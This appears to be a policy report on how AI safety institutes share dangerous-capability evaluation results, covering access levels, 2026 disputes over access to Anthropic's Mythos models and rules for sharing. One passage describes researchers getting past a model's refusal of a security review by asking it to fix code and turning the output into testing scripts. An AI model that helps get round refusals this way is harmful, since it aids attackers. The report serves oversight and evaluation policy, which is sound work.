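# Sharing AI evaluation results between safety institutes when only some can test the models

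## The institutes, their network and their voluntary agreements with companies

Several governments run public bodies that test the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. The first opened in 2023 under the name "AI safety institute". Official names now vary (safety institute, security institute, centre, office), but this report uses "institute" for all of them.

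A few institutes can run the newest models, often before release, because the companies that build the models agree to it. For any given model, the institutes that can run it are testing institutes, and those that have to learn about its behaviour from others are receiving institutes. An institute can be a testing institute for one company's model and a receiving institute for another's. When a company publishes a model's parameters, which makes it an open-weight model, any institute with enough computing power can test it.

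### What an evaluation measures

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) describes an evaluation as an empirical test of what an AI system can do and how it behaves in areas of risk such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological misuse.

Suppose an institute wants to know how well a model can hack. It builds 20 small simulated computer networks, hides a file in each, and gives the model ten attempts per network to find the file. The model succeeds in 50 of the 200 attempts, or 25 percent. This success rate is of limited use because it doesn't show how the successes were spread across the networks. If the model succeeded about one time in four on every network, an attacker with ten independent attempts at one network would have about a 94 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.75^10). If the model instead succeeded every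 time on five networks and never on the other fifteen, extra attempts would not help the attacker.

The figure also depends on how hard the testers tried. With a better prompt, a set of hacking tools or a larger computing budget, the same model might reach 40 percent. This effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports that the institutes agree evaluators should choose between measuring best-case performance and performance in expected real-world use, and should report what elicitation they did. An institute worried about misuse will usually want the best case, since a determined attacker will make the effort too.

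Pre-deployment testing is evaluation of a model before the company releases it. It gives a government results while the company can still strengthen the safeguards, delay the launch or restrict who gets the model. After release, the users include people who want to misuse the model, and a company that has published its parameters cannot withdraw them. There is some evidence that government testing leads to fixes, though it comes from the parties themselves. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), which houses the American institute, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had each described specific security improvements resulting from American evaluations done in partnership with UK AISI.

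### The institutes and their means

The American institute has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, under President Biden's 2023 executive order. In 2025 the Commerce Department turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, the department complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". CAISSI here refers to the institute under all three names.

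NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes among the centre's tasks making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISSI is also to represent US interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This task gives it a reason to hesitate before sharing a worrying result about an American model with a foreign regulator. That is an inference from the centre's stated tasks, not evidence of what it has done in any particular case.

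In 2026, the administration reportedly pushed out one CAISSI director, the former Anthropic employee Collin Burns, after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026) reported in July that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. The head of NIST took over as acting director. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. The centre also lacks a firm legal footing. By June, a bill to put it into law and authorise its funding had got as far as House committee approval, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

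For institutes in other countries, the most important change may be that the US centre has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported this in November, adding that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on particular AI systems had stopped appearing. A public report reaches every receiving institute at once and requires no agreement between governments. NIST does list guidance on preparing for incidents that CAISSI issued under its new name, but this guidance doesn't show how particular models performed.

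According to the same article, CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, which puts UK AISI at roughly $80 million. Other press accounts give $15 million for the American centre. The two figures are hard to reconcile from outside, but even the higher one would leave UK AISI with more than five times as much money. Of the two main testing institutes, the much smaller one is therefore in the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters.

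Unlike most of the other institutes, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also enforces a law, the EU's AI Act. Canada has the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, whose abbreviation is also CAISI, and France has the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Japan, Korea, Singapore and Australia each have an AI safety institute. Kenya also takes part in the institutes' joint work, although it did not sign the Seoul statement that started that work.

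Budgets for this group are harder to compare. According to NIST's November 2024 fact sheet on the launch of an international network of institutes, Korea committed $1.8 million a year for four years to research on AI-generated content through its institute's programme, and Australia's national science agency contributed about $1.4 million a year. These figures cover single research projects, so they give only a sense of scale. INESIA has published advice on what evaluators should prioritise when they are short of time, computing power, access and expertise, as many of its counterparts presumably are.

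### A network for methods more than for results

Governments agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to link their institutes. As CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) points out, the Seoul Statement set no specific goals or mechanisms and only suggested that cooperation "may include" sharing relevant information and exchanging or jointly developing evaluations.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. NIST said in its fact sheet that the Network would help members "minimize duplication of resources", and announced a first joint test, on an open-weight model.

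The network's founding mission statement refers to members sharing results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". EOC's *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a summary from Cyprus, uses "exchanging insights" instead, which is weaker still because an institute can offer an insight without sharing the numbers behind it. In either wording, "as appropriate" lets the institute that holds a result decide whether to share it. Other institutes have no right to request results and no date by which to expect them.

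In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development as reasons for the new name. The new name describes a technical discipline and omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their names. The release says the Network exchanges knowledge about evaluation so that countries can align on best practices, but it doesn't mention exchanging evaluation results.

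The name change alone may not mean much, since the ten members stayed the same and two institutes that want to exchange results can do so without the Network. Still, the Network's work since then fits the new title. Its members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed a first guidance document, which, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), advises third-party evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making evaluations comparable and eliciting capabilities, among other things. In February 2026, fifteen months after the founding, the members still listed "What information should be shared, and what should not?" among their open questions. The public evidence shows that institutes use the Network to agree on how to measure, but it is much less clear whether they also use it to share results.

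### What the companies have agreed to

Most testing before release depends on voluntary agreements in which a company gives an institute access to its models. The American institute announced its first two in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum of understanding sets up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release, and for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums are not legally binding. A company can therefore stop cooperating if it dislikes how an institute handles its results.

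On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then still called CAISI, added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities, and a spokesperson told Axios that those partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do even where the public version would refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. This access makes the results more informative about risk, but it probably also makes some of them harder to share.

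Weeks later, an executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers would give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" for 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Companies can choose whether to take part, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House announced on 1 August that the framework was complete but declined to disclose its contents or the participating companies, according to *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of freedom-of-information requests from Protect Democracy, an American non-profit. Protect Democracy (2026) told a court that, by 1 September, two of the bodies it had asked, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, had not acknowledged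 the requests.

The United Kingdom also relies on developers' consent. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed in principle to government testing before release, and UK AISI has since worked without a statutory right to demand access to models.

The published information about the American agreements does not show whether an institute that has tested a model under one of them may pass the result to another government. NIST announced the agreements of 2024 and 2026 in press releases that describe them without reproducing their text. The May 2026 release uses the phrase "information-sharing", but the surrounding sentences concern product improvements by the companies, a clear understanding "in government" of AI capabilities, evaluators from across the US government and a taskforce of federal agencies. The natural reading is that the companies and the US government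 share information with each other, and that federal agencies then share it among themselves. On the British side, the official announcements about the Network do not give the conditions on which companies grant UK AISI access, which could include a strict confidentiality clause or none at all.

The one visible exception is cooperation between the two main testing institutes. In 2024 the American institute said it planned to give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety improvements "in close collaboration" with its British partner, and by September 2025 the two institutes had jointly evaluated those companies' systems. NIST lists another joint exercise since then. But both institutes had their own dealings with the companies, so their cooperation is poor evidence of what Canada, Kenya or Japan could expect to be told about a model they cannot run.

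### Three questions about shared results

Just before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues briefly set out the arguments for and against sharing results. Institutes would understand the risks better and duplicate less work, and those without access to the models could stay well informed. But companies might be less willing to sign voluntary agreements if they knew that results would circulate more widely, and governments might withhold findings that touch on national security. The first American agreements were then less than three months old, and there was little experience to check these arguments against, though there is more by late 2026.

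Sharing results between institutes raises three questions. The first is what an institute gains from a result about a model it cannot run, since two models with very different hacking abilities can have the same 25 percent success rate. The second is what companies do when institutes pass results on, since the voluntary agreements do not oblige companies to stay in them. The third is which tests are worth repeating, since a single test may be wrong but an institute with $10 million a year cannot afford to repeat many.

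## Degrees of model access, and who decides who gets it

An institute with "access" to a model may only be able to send it questions and read the answers, or it may also be able to retrain the model, look at its inner workings and read the company's own test reports. News reports and official statements tend to call all of these "access".

### From questions and answers to a model's internals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) splits access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how much time they get.

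Access to the model itself can be divided into three levels. Black-box access lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal quantities and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access lets them see and change what the model computes on its way to an answer.

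Deeper access matters partly because it makes measurements more precise. If a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question about pathogens 25 percent of the time, black-box evaluators who ask the question 100 times will typically be off by about four percentage points. Grey-box evaluators can get the 25 percent from a single query by reading the log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. This helps less with a long hacking task, where success depends on thousands of successive choices. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that a model's safety training hides. White-box methods have uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning alone missed, although researchers have shown this mainly on open-weight models.

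Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and a leaked record of how evaluators got around the safeguards would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and signing confidentiality agreements with evaluators. But those agreements may also stop an evaluator from telling anyone else, including other institutes, what it found.

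The information a company supplies can vary just as much. At the low end, OpenAI told METR, a non-profit evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This gave METR some reassurance but no way to judge how well OpenAI had tested. At the high end, a company could hand over its full test reports and transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one before.

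| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box queries, including versions without safety training and with safety filters off | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients (the model's internal states and training signals), the filters themselves |
| Information | Instructions and tools the model runs with, broad topics in its training data, the company's assertions about its own tests, a description of the safeguards | Settings used in the released product, detailed methods behind the company's tests | Full internal reports and transcripts, a breakdown of the training data |
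| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

The levels are meant to fill a gap in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code and AL2 as the best access companies have offered so far. They say no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public information, so the real arrangements may be better or worse than they thought.

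The code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with so little time can usually find only the obvious weaknesses, because they cannot build new tests or rerun failed ones. In separate work on safeguards, however, OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and the American institute several versions of their safety filters and details of known vulnerabilities, which Charnock and colleagues class as AL2 access. A single level therefore cannot describe UK AISI's access, which was AL2 in the safeguards work but below AL1 for time in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 evaluation.

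More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Log-probabilities reduce the number of attempts an evaluator needs, but most deeper forms of access take longer to use. A longer testing period also has a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model and release a version the institute didn't test.

### Safeguards, versions and release dates

Two institutes with black-box access to what looks like the same model can be testing different things. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable 5, the version for general use, automatically passes certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. An institute that had only Fable 5 and asked it to break into a network might therefore measure Opus 4.8 instead.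 An institute with Mythos 5 would presumably get much closer to the underlying model's real ability.

Model versions also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, about a month after its first tests of Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a version of the model saved during its development). *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this checkpoint completed a simulated network attack that no model had completed before. An institute that had received only the April results would have underestimated the newer checkpoint, which had the same name.

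Once a company sells a model openly, any institute can use the public version, but Charnock and colleagues warn that the model's safeguards can hide its real abilities and that query limits can keep evaluators from running enough attempts. If the company releases the model only to chosen partners, an institute outside that group has nothing to test, even after release. The disputes of 2026 began with a model released this way.

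### April and May 2026: the companies choose

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model public, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Anthropic was concerned about the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to a closed group of partners, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and patch weaknesses before attackers found them.

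UK AISI was also able to test Mythos Preview, and published an evaluation of its hacking abilities in April. EU bodies could not test the model. As late as May, UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic decided who got access. Its stated reason for limiting access doesn't explain why it included UK AISI but excluded EU bodies. UK AISI's record of testing earlier Anthropic models is probably part of the explanation.

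In May, OpenAI instead offered the European Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without waiting for a long negotiation. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier credited the company's "transparency". The Commission had not yet decided who would use the model, but Regnier named the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and the Commission's digital department as candidates. When a journalist asked how the Commission would keep such access out of the wrong hands, he gave no specifics, which a company would presumably want before letting in a new tester.

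The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access, and Regnier would not say whether it had formally asked. In late May, after EU lobbying, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to the model, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of that access. Neither has explained publicly what they disagreed about, but judging by the taxonomy, they may have had to settle which version ENISA would get, with which safeguards, for how long, and with what supporting information.

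The choice of ENISA also matters for sharing because the EU's institute is the AI Office. Unless the AI Office got access separately, it would have to learn about Mythos from ENISA, making it a receiving institute even though both bodies belong to the EU.

### June: Washington restricts foreign access

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in early June. On 16 June, a British minister told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to both models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

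By then the US government had imposed export controls on the two models. In the same debate, a member of the Lords complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes' notice. The controls concerned access by foreigners, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone days after releasing them, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The company may have had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

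A research paper set off the controls. According to Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had asked to assess the paper, the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then asked the models to fix the code and, through several manual steps, turned the output into scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the models worse at repairing software. By her own account, she was the only outside expert to have read the paper, so others could not easily check her description. She and 41 others from the security industry asked the Commerce Department to lift the controls, pointing out that other available models had comparable abilities.

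The American institute had little say in any of this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a decision that formally belonged to the Commerce Department but came out of a struggle between people close to the president, including the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, but the evaluations apparently had little effect on the outcome. Testing a model, even for the government that controls access to it, evidently doesn't guarantee influence over who else may test it.

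The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July, but it remained unclear whether foreign institutions could get access to Mythos. This further delayed the talks over access for ENISA, even though Anthropic had already offered it and the EU wanted it.

### September: Britain loses its place

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the *Financial Times* reported that this was the first time anyone had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did receive it. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes the model as having relaxed safeguards, which makes the public version of its sister model a poor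 substitute.

UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, addressed the institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 in a letter that month. Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, had written to him on 7 September to press for a meeting that the committee had requested in July for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Byrne's letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), doesn't mention model access. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the relevant passage of de Zoete's letter, which says Anthropic had stated at the launch that no foreign organisation could use Mythos 5.1. The letter also says that UK AISI was in daily conversation with its industry partners, including Anthropic. It confirms the main point of the newspaper report. In the quoted passage, de Zoete gives no reason for the limit, but he presents it as applying to every foreign organisation,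 which makes it seem less like a snub to Britain.

Anthropic gave no public reason either, so it is hard to say who made the decision. Its announcement said the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to widen access to domestic and international partners, which suggests that the limit was not purely its own choice. But the British government pointed out that UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at almost the same time, so any general U.S. rule against early British testing apparently did not apply to OpenAI.

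ENISA had access to Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic's offer, but not to Mythos 5.1. The EU had negotiated for access all summer, and Mythos 5 was no longer the newest model by the time testing began.

Clearer evidence of the American government's part came two weeks later, on 24 September, when *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they're American companies" and said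 this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

That last claim is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's access to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. The official could still be right if American testers went first each time, but the public accounts don't establish the order. An informal preference may also have become firmer over the summer.

Anthropic appeared to be complying with the request, and OpenAI declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, linked the request to models the two companies had launched on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI could presumably still use any versions on public sale, but it stood to lose access before launch and access to the special versions with fewer safeguards.

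Some analysts saw the start of a lasting change. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute argued that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years "is unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, objected that leaving UK AISI out means less testing overall, because it has more capacity than its American counterpart.

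### October and November: access returns, with conditions unknown

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the American request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Neither the White House nor the companies responded when Reuters asked about the reversal, and nobody in Washington seems to have given a public reason.

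The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that UK AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked for weeks with the US government and the developers to "retain" access, including in talks at a gathering in Scotland and at the United Nations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported instead that testing had resumed. Narayan's use of "retain" is understandable because, as The Indian Express noted, ministers had never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely.

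Narayan's example is limited evidence because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list every model under test, so his announcement does not show whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. He was also cautious about the future, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

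On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he was opening up UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). It is unclear from the announcement whether this means evaluation methods, staff time or results. Britain can share its methods and staff time as it likes, but it cannot share access to a model that an American company has supplied voluntarily, and it may not be free to pass on the results either.

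### Two gatekeepers

Through May, the company decided which institutes could test its model. From June, an institute outside the United States could test it only if the company agreed and the American government did not object. A company's refusal and a government's objection call for different responses.

An institute that wants access from a company can offer better security, accept a narrower test or provide findings that help the company improve its product. The EU's talks with Anthropic were slow, but such offers can work in talks of that kind. They are not much use when the company's home government restricts access. A government can restrict several companies at once, at very short notice, for reasons that have little to do with how any institute behaves. Britain responded through ministers and diplomats in September and October, and a smaller country without Britain's standing in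 Washington might have waited much longer than a few weeks.

The institutes' own governments never decided who got access during the year. The UK has no statutory right to demand access to models. The Commission has legal powers over AI companies, but it lobbied and negotiated for access to Mythos.

It can also be hard to tell from outside whether the company or the government made a decision. The White House made a request, not an order, and Anthropic could in principle have refused. After the June controls, though, it knew that the administration could cut off its foreign customers within hours. A company in that position may well agree to a request it would otherwise have resisted, or hold a model back before anyone asks. Mythos 5.1 could be an example, but this can't be confirmed because Anthropic has not given its reasons.

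### A tester of one model and a receiver for the next

In early September, UK AISI was a testing institute for GPT-6 Astra and a receiving institute for Mythos 5.1. ENISA, if it counts as a tester, was one for Mythos 5 but not for its successor. A sharing arrangement that permanently named some institutes as testers and the rest as receivers would have been wrong within months. Assigning these roles separately for each model version would work better.

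This instability gives the larger institutes a selfish reason to share. In April UK AISI had results on Mythos Preview that others lacked, but by September it would have benefited from someone else's results on Mythos 5.1. The American institute has less reason to worry about losing access, since no foreign government has kept it from an American model, but it can still gain from British work. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American institute. Most other members of the Network weren't involved in the disputes of 2026, presumably because they had no early access to lose.

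When UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, the obvious substitute was an American test result. The two institutes have a memorandum of understanding on sharing research and model testing, according to Transformer, but it is unknown whether they used it in this case. Official statements and press coverage from those weeks do not mention London receiving an American result. This is weak evidence that none was shared, because a confidential or classified exchange would leave no public trace. UK AISI could not rely on a published result, because the US administration had stopped the American institute from publishing its model assessments in June, before Britain needed one. By November, the Associated Press reported, the White House had also asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which may make even a private exchange with London a political decision.

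## What a test result contains and how far each part can be shared

When UK AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1, its American counterpart could in principle have sent it anything from a one-sentence verdict to a complete copy of the tests. The verdict would have revealed very little. The complete copy would have let UK AISI rerun the tests on other models, but a leak could have helped attackers and made the tests useless. Whether institutes should share a result therefore depends a lot on which part of it they would be sharing.

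### From the verdict to the tasks

In the invented hacking test from earlier, a model found the hidden file in 50 of 200 attempts across 20 simulated networks. The testing institute finishes with an overall judgement, a set of scores, a description of the exact model and settings, the transcripts and logs, the 20 networks, and the prompts and tools that got the best performance out of the model.

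The overall judgement might be that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker significant help. A receiving institute could use that judgement alone to brief ministers or warn hospitals, but it wouldn't know how the testers reached it. Sharing the judgement reveals few trade secrets, although competitors and investors who saw it before the model's release would learn roughly how strong the model is.

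Companies may be much more willing to share a judgement than the evidence behind it. For example, Anthropic let METR state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

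Two parties can also reach different judgements from the same evidence. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report. It agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An institute with only the two judgements could not tell which was right.

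Scores let a receiver compare models if the testers also report the uncertainty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's institute for the Network and published by ISED, the Canadian industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range to expect if the testers used a different set of similar questions, is 74 to 89 percent. A similar calculation for a second model with 87 correct answers gives a range of about 79 to 92 percent, so its lead may well be due to chance.

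The receiver also needs to know what the testers counted. If the 200 hacking attempts were independent, the 25 percent success rate would have an uncertainty range of about 20 to 31 percent. If the model either always or never succeeded on a given network, the test has only 20 independent observations, and the range is about 11 to 47 percent. A score for each network would show which case applies. An attacker could also use those scores to choose which kinds of network to target, so detailed scores are more useful but also more sensitive.

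The description of the tested configuration covers the model version, the safeguards, the tools, the computing budget and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Without it, a receiving institute can't tell whether the result applies to the model on sale in its own country. A score for Mythos 5, for example, could badly overstate what Fable 5, the public version, would do. Sharing most of this information carries little risk. The exceptions are unannounced versions and details the company supplied in confidence, such as the model's architecture, which Adan and colleagues list among the things institutes might prefer to withhold.

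Transcripts record each command the model gave and each response it got. A receiver can read them to find out whether the model broke in or only stumbled on a bug in the simulation. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, made a similar point to the Associated Press about AI agents that book flights, saying that testers who check only the final booking can miss a huge mistake along the way. But the transcript of a successful attack also gives human attackers a worked example. It usually reveals the task too, so withholding the tasks protects little if the institute shares full transcripts.

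An institute that receives the tasks themselves could test the models it can run, such as open-weight ones, and compare their scores with those of the closed model. But some tasks contain dangerous material, such as correct answers to questions about making weapons. Even harmless tasks lose their value if they end up in a later model's training data, because the model can then score well from memory. Evaluators sometimes put distinctive pieces of text, called canary strings, in published tests to help detect this. ISED still thinks evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of their test items, because developers can use the published ones to generate similar training data. An institute that keeps its tasks secret can still explain how it built and validated them, and supply invented examples.

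The elicitation methods are probably the hardest part to share. If better prompts and tools raised the model's success rate from 25 to 40 percent, a receiving institute would want to try them on every other model it tests, but criminals and rival developers would want them too. Adan and colleagues suggest institutes might share methods for national security evaluations only where their countries already exchange intelligence and have the secure facilities to do so. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, but the other six members of the Network, including Kenya and Singapore, do not.

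### Thurnherr's two questions

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposed a rule for deciding what the British and American institutes should pass to the rest of the Network. The rule applies to information that would do some good if shared, for example by building other institutes' capacity, creating trust or helping institutes agree. It sorts this information into three classes based on whether it includes sensitive or proprietary material, and whether a leak could advance research into more capable AI or increase national security risks.

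| Answers to the two questions | Decision | Class |
|---|---|---|
| "No" to both | Share with the Network | "No Brainers" |
| At least one "unclear" and no "yes" | Decide case by case, according to domestic priorities | "Gray Area" |
| At least one "yes" | Do not share with the Network for now, but perhaps with a trusted ally | "High Trust" |

The "No Brainers" include lessons on setting up an institute, standards for evaluation and risk management, definitions of AI incidents, and testing software such as UK AISI's Inspect, none of which is a result about a particular model.

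Most results fall into the "Gray Area". This class includes results from tests done after a model's release, and results from earlier tests if the institute waits until release to share them. Thurnherr also puts preliminary research, risk estimates, capability forecasts and detailed evaluation methods there. If the institute wants to share pre-release test results before release, they belong to the "High Trust" class. That class also includes access to the unreleased model, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as model weights and training data.

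Thurnherr treats release as the dividing line because an early leak could help a company's competitors or a rival state. Sharing early could also damage an institute's relationship with the company. These risks are smaller after release, though Thurnherr thinks a very detailed result could still cause trouble.

Some of the placements are hard to reconcile with the rule. Thurnherr says that leaked evaluation methods could help malicious actors bring out the dangerous abilities being tested for. That seems to imply a "yes" to the second question, which would move detailed methods from the "Gray Area" to "High Trust". Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are broad and need splitting. One way to split them is to separate a result into its parts, because a description of the settings and a working attack method shouldn't be shared under the same rules.

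Models are also not always released to everyone at once. When UK AISI published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026, some companies were already using the model, but almost no one else had access. Under Thurnherr's categories, it is unclear whether such a result counts as shared before or after deployment.

### A warning that cannot wait for release

Suppose UK AISI tests a model six weeks before its public release and finds that it can take over a type of control system used by waterworks in dozens of countries. The finding reveals what an unannounced product can do, and attackers could learn from a leak which control system to target. The answer to both of Thurnherr's questions is yes, so UK AISI should not share the finding with the Network for now.

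On release day the finding moves to the "Gray Area", and UK AISI can start considering whether to share it. By then anyone with an account can use the model, and waterworks in Kenya have lost six weeks in which they could have repaired or disconnected the vulnerable systems. Thurnherr does allow sharing with individual allies, which would probably help the United States but is less likely to help Kenya.

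Both questions, however, are about the harm a leak could do. Thurnherr considers the harm from staying silent only at the start, when asking whether sharing would be beneficial at all, and a routine score can pass that test as easily as an urgent warning. An institute could also ask what the receiving country could do with the information before release, and how bad it would be if the country heard nothing.

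Secrecy will sometimes still be the better choice. If nobody can repair the control systems in six weeks, a warning may do little except give attackers more chances to learn about the flaw. UK AISI might also persuade the company to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards, which would protect every country without telling any of them. But the company doesn't have to agree, and safeguards can fail.

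The parts of this result are easy to separate. The waterworks need to know about the flaw and how soon they should fix it, but not the model's name, its scores or the transcripts. UK AISI could send such a warning to every member of the Network and withhold almost everything that made the full result sensitive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing had a similar purpose.

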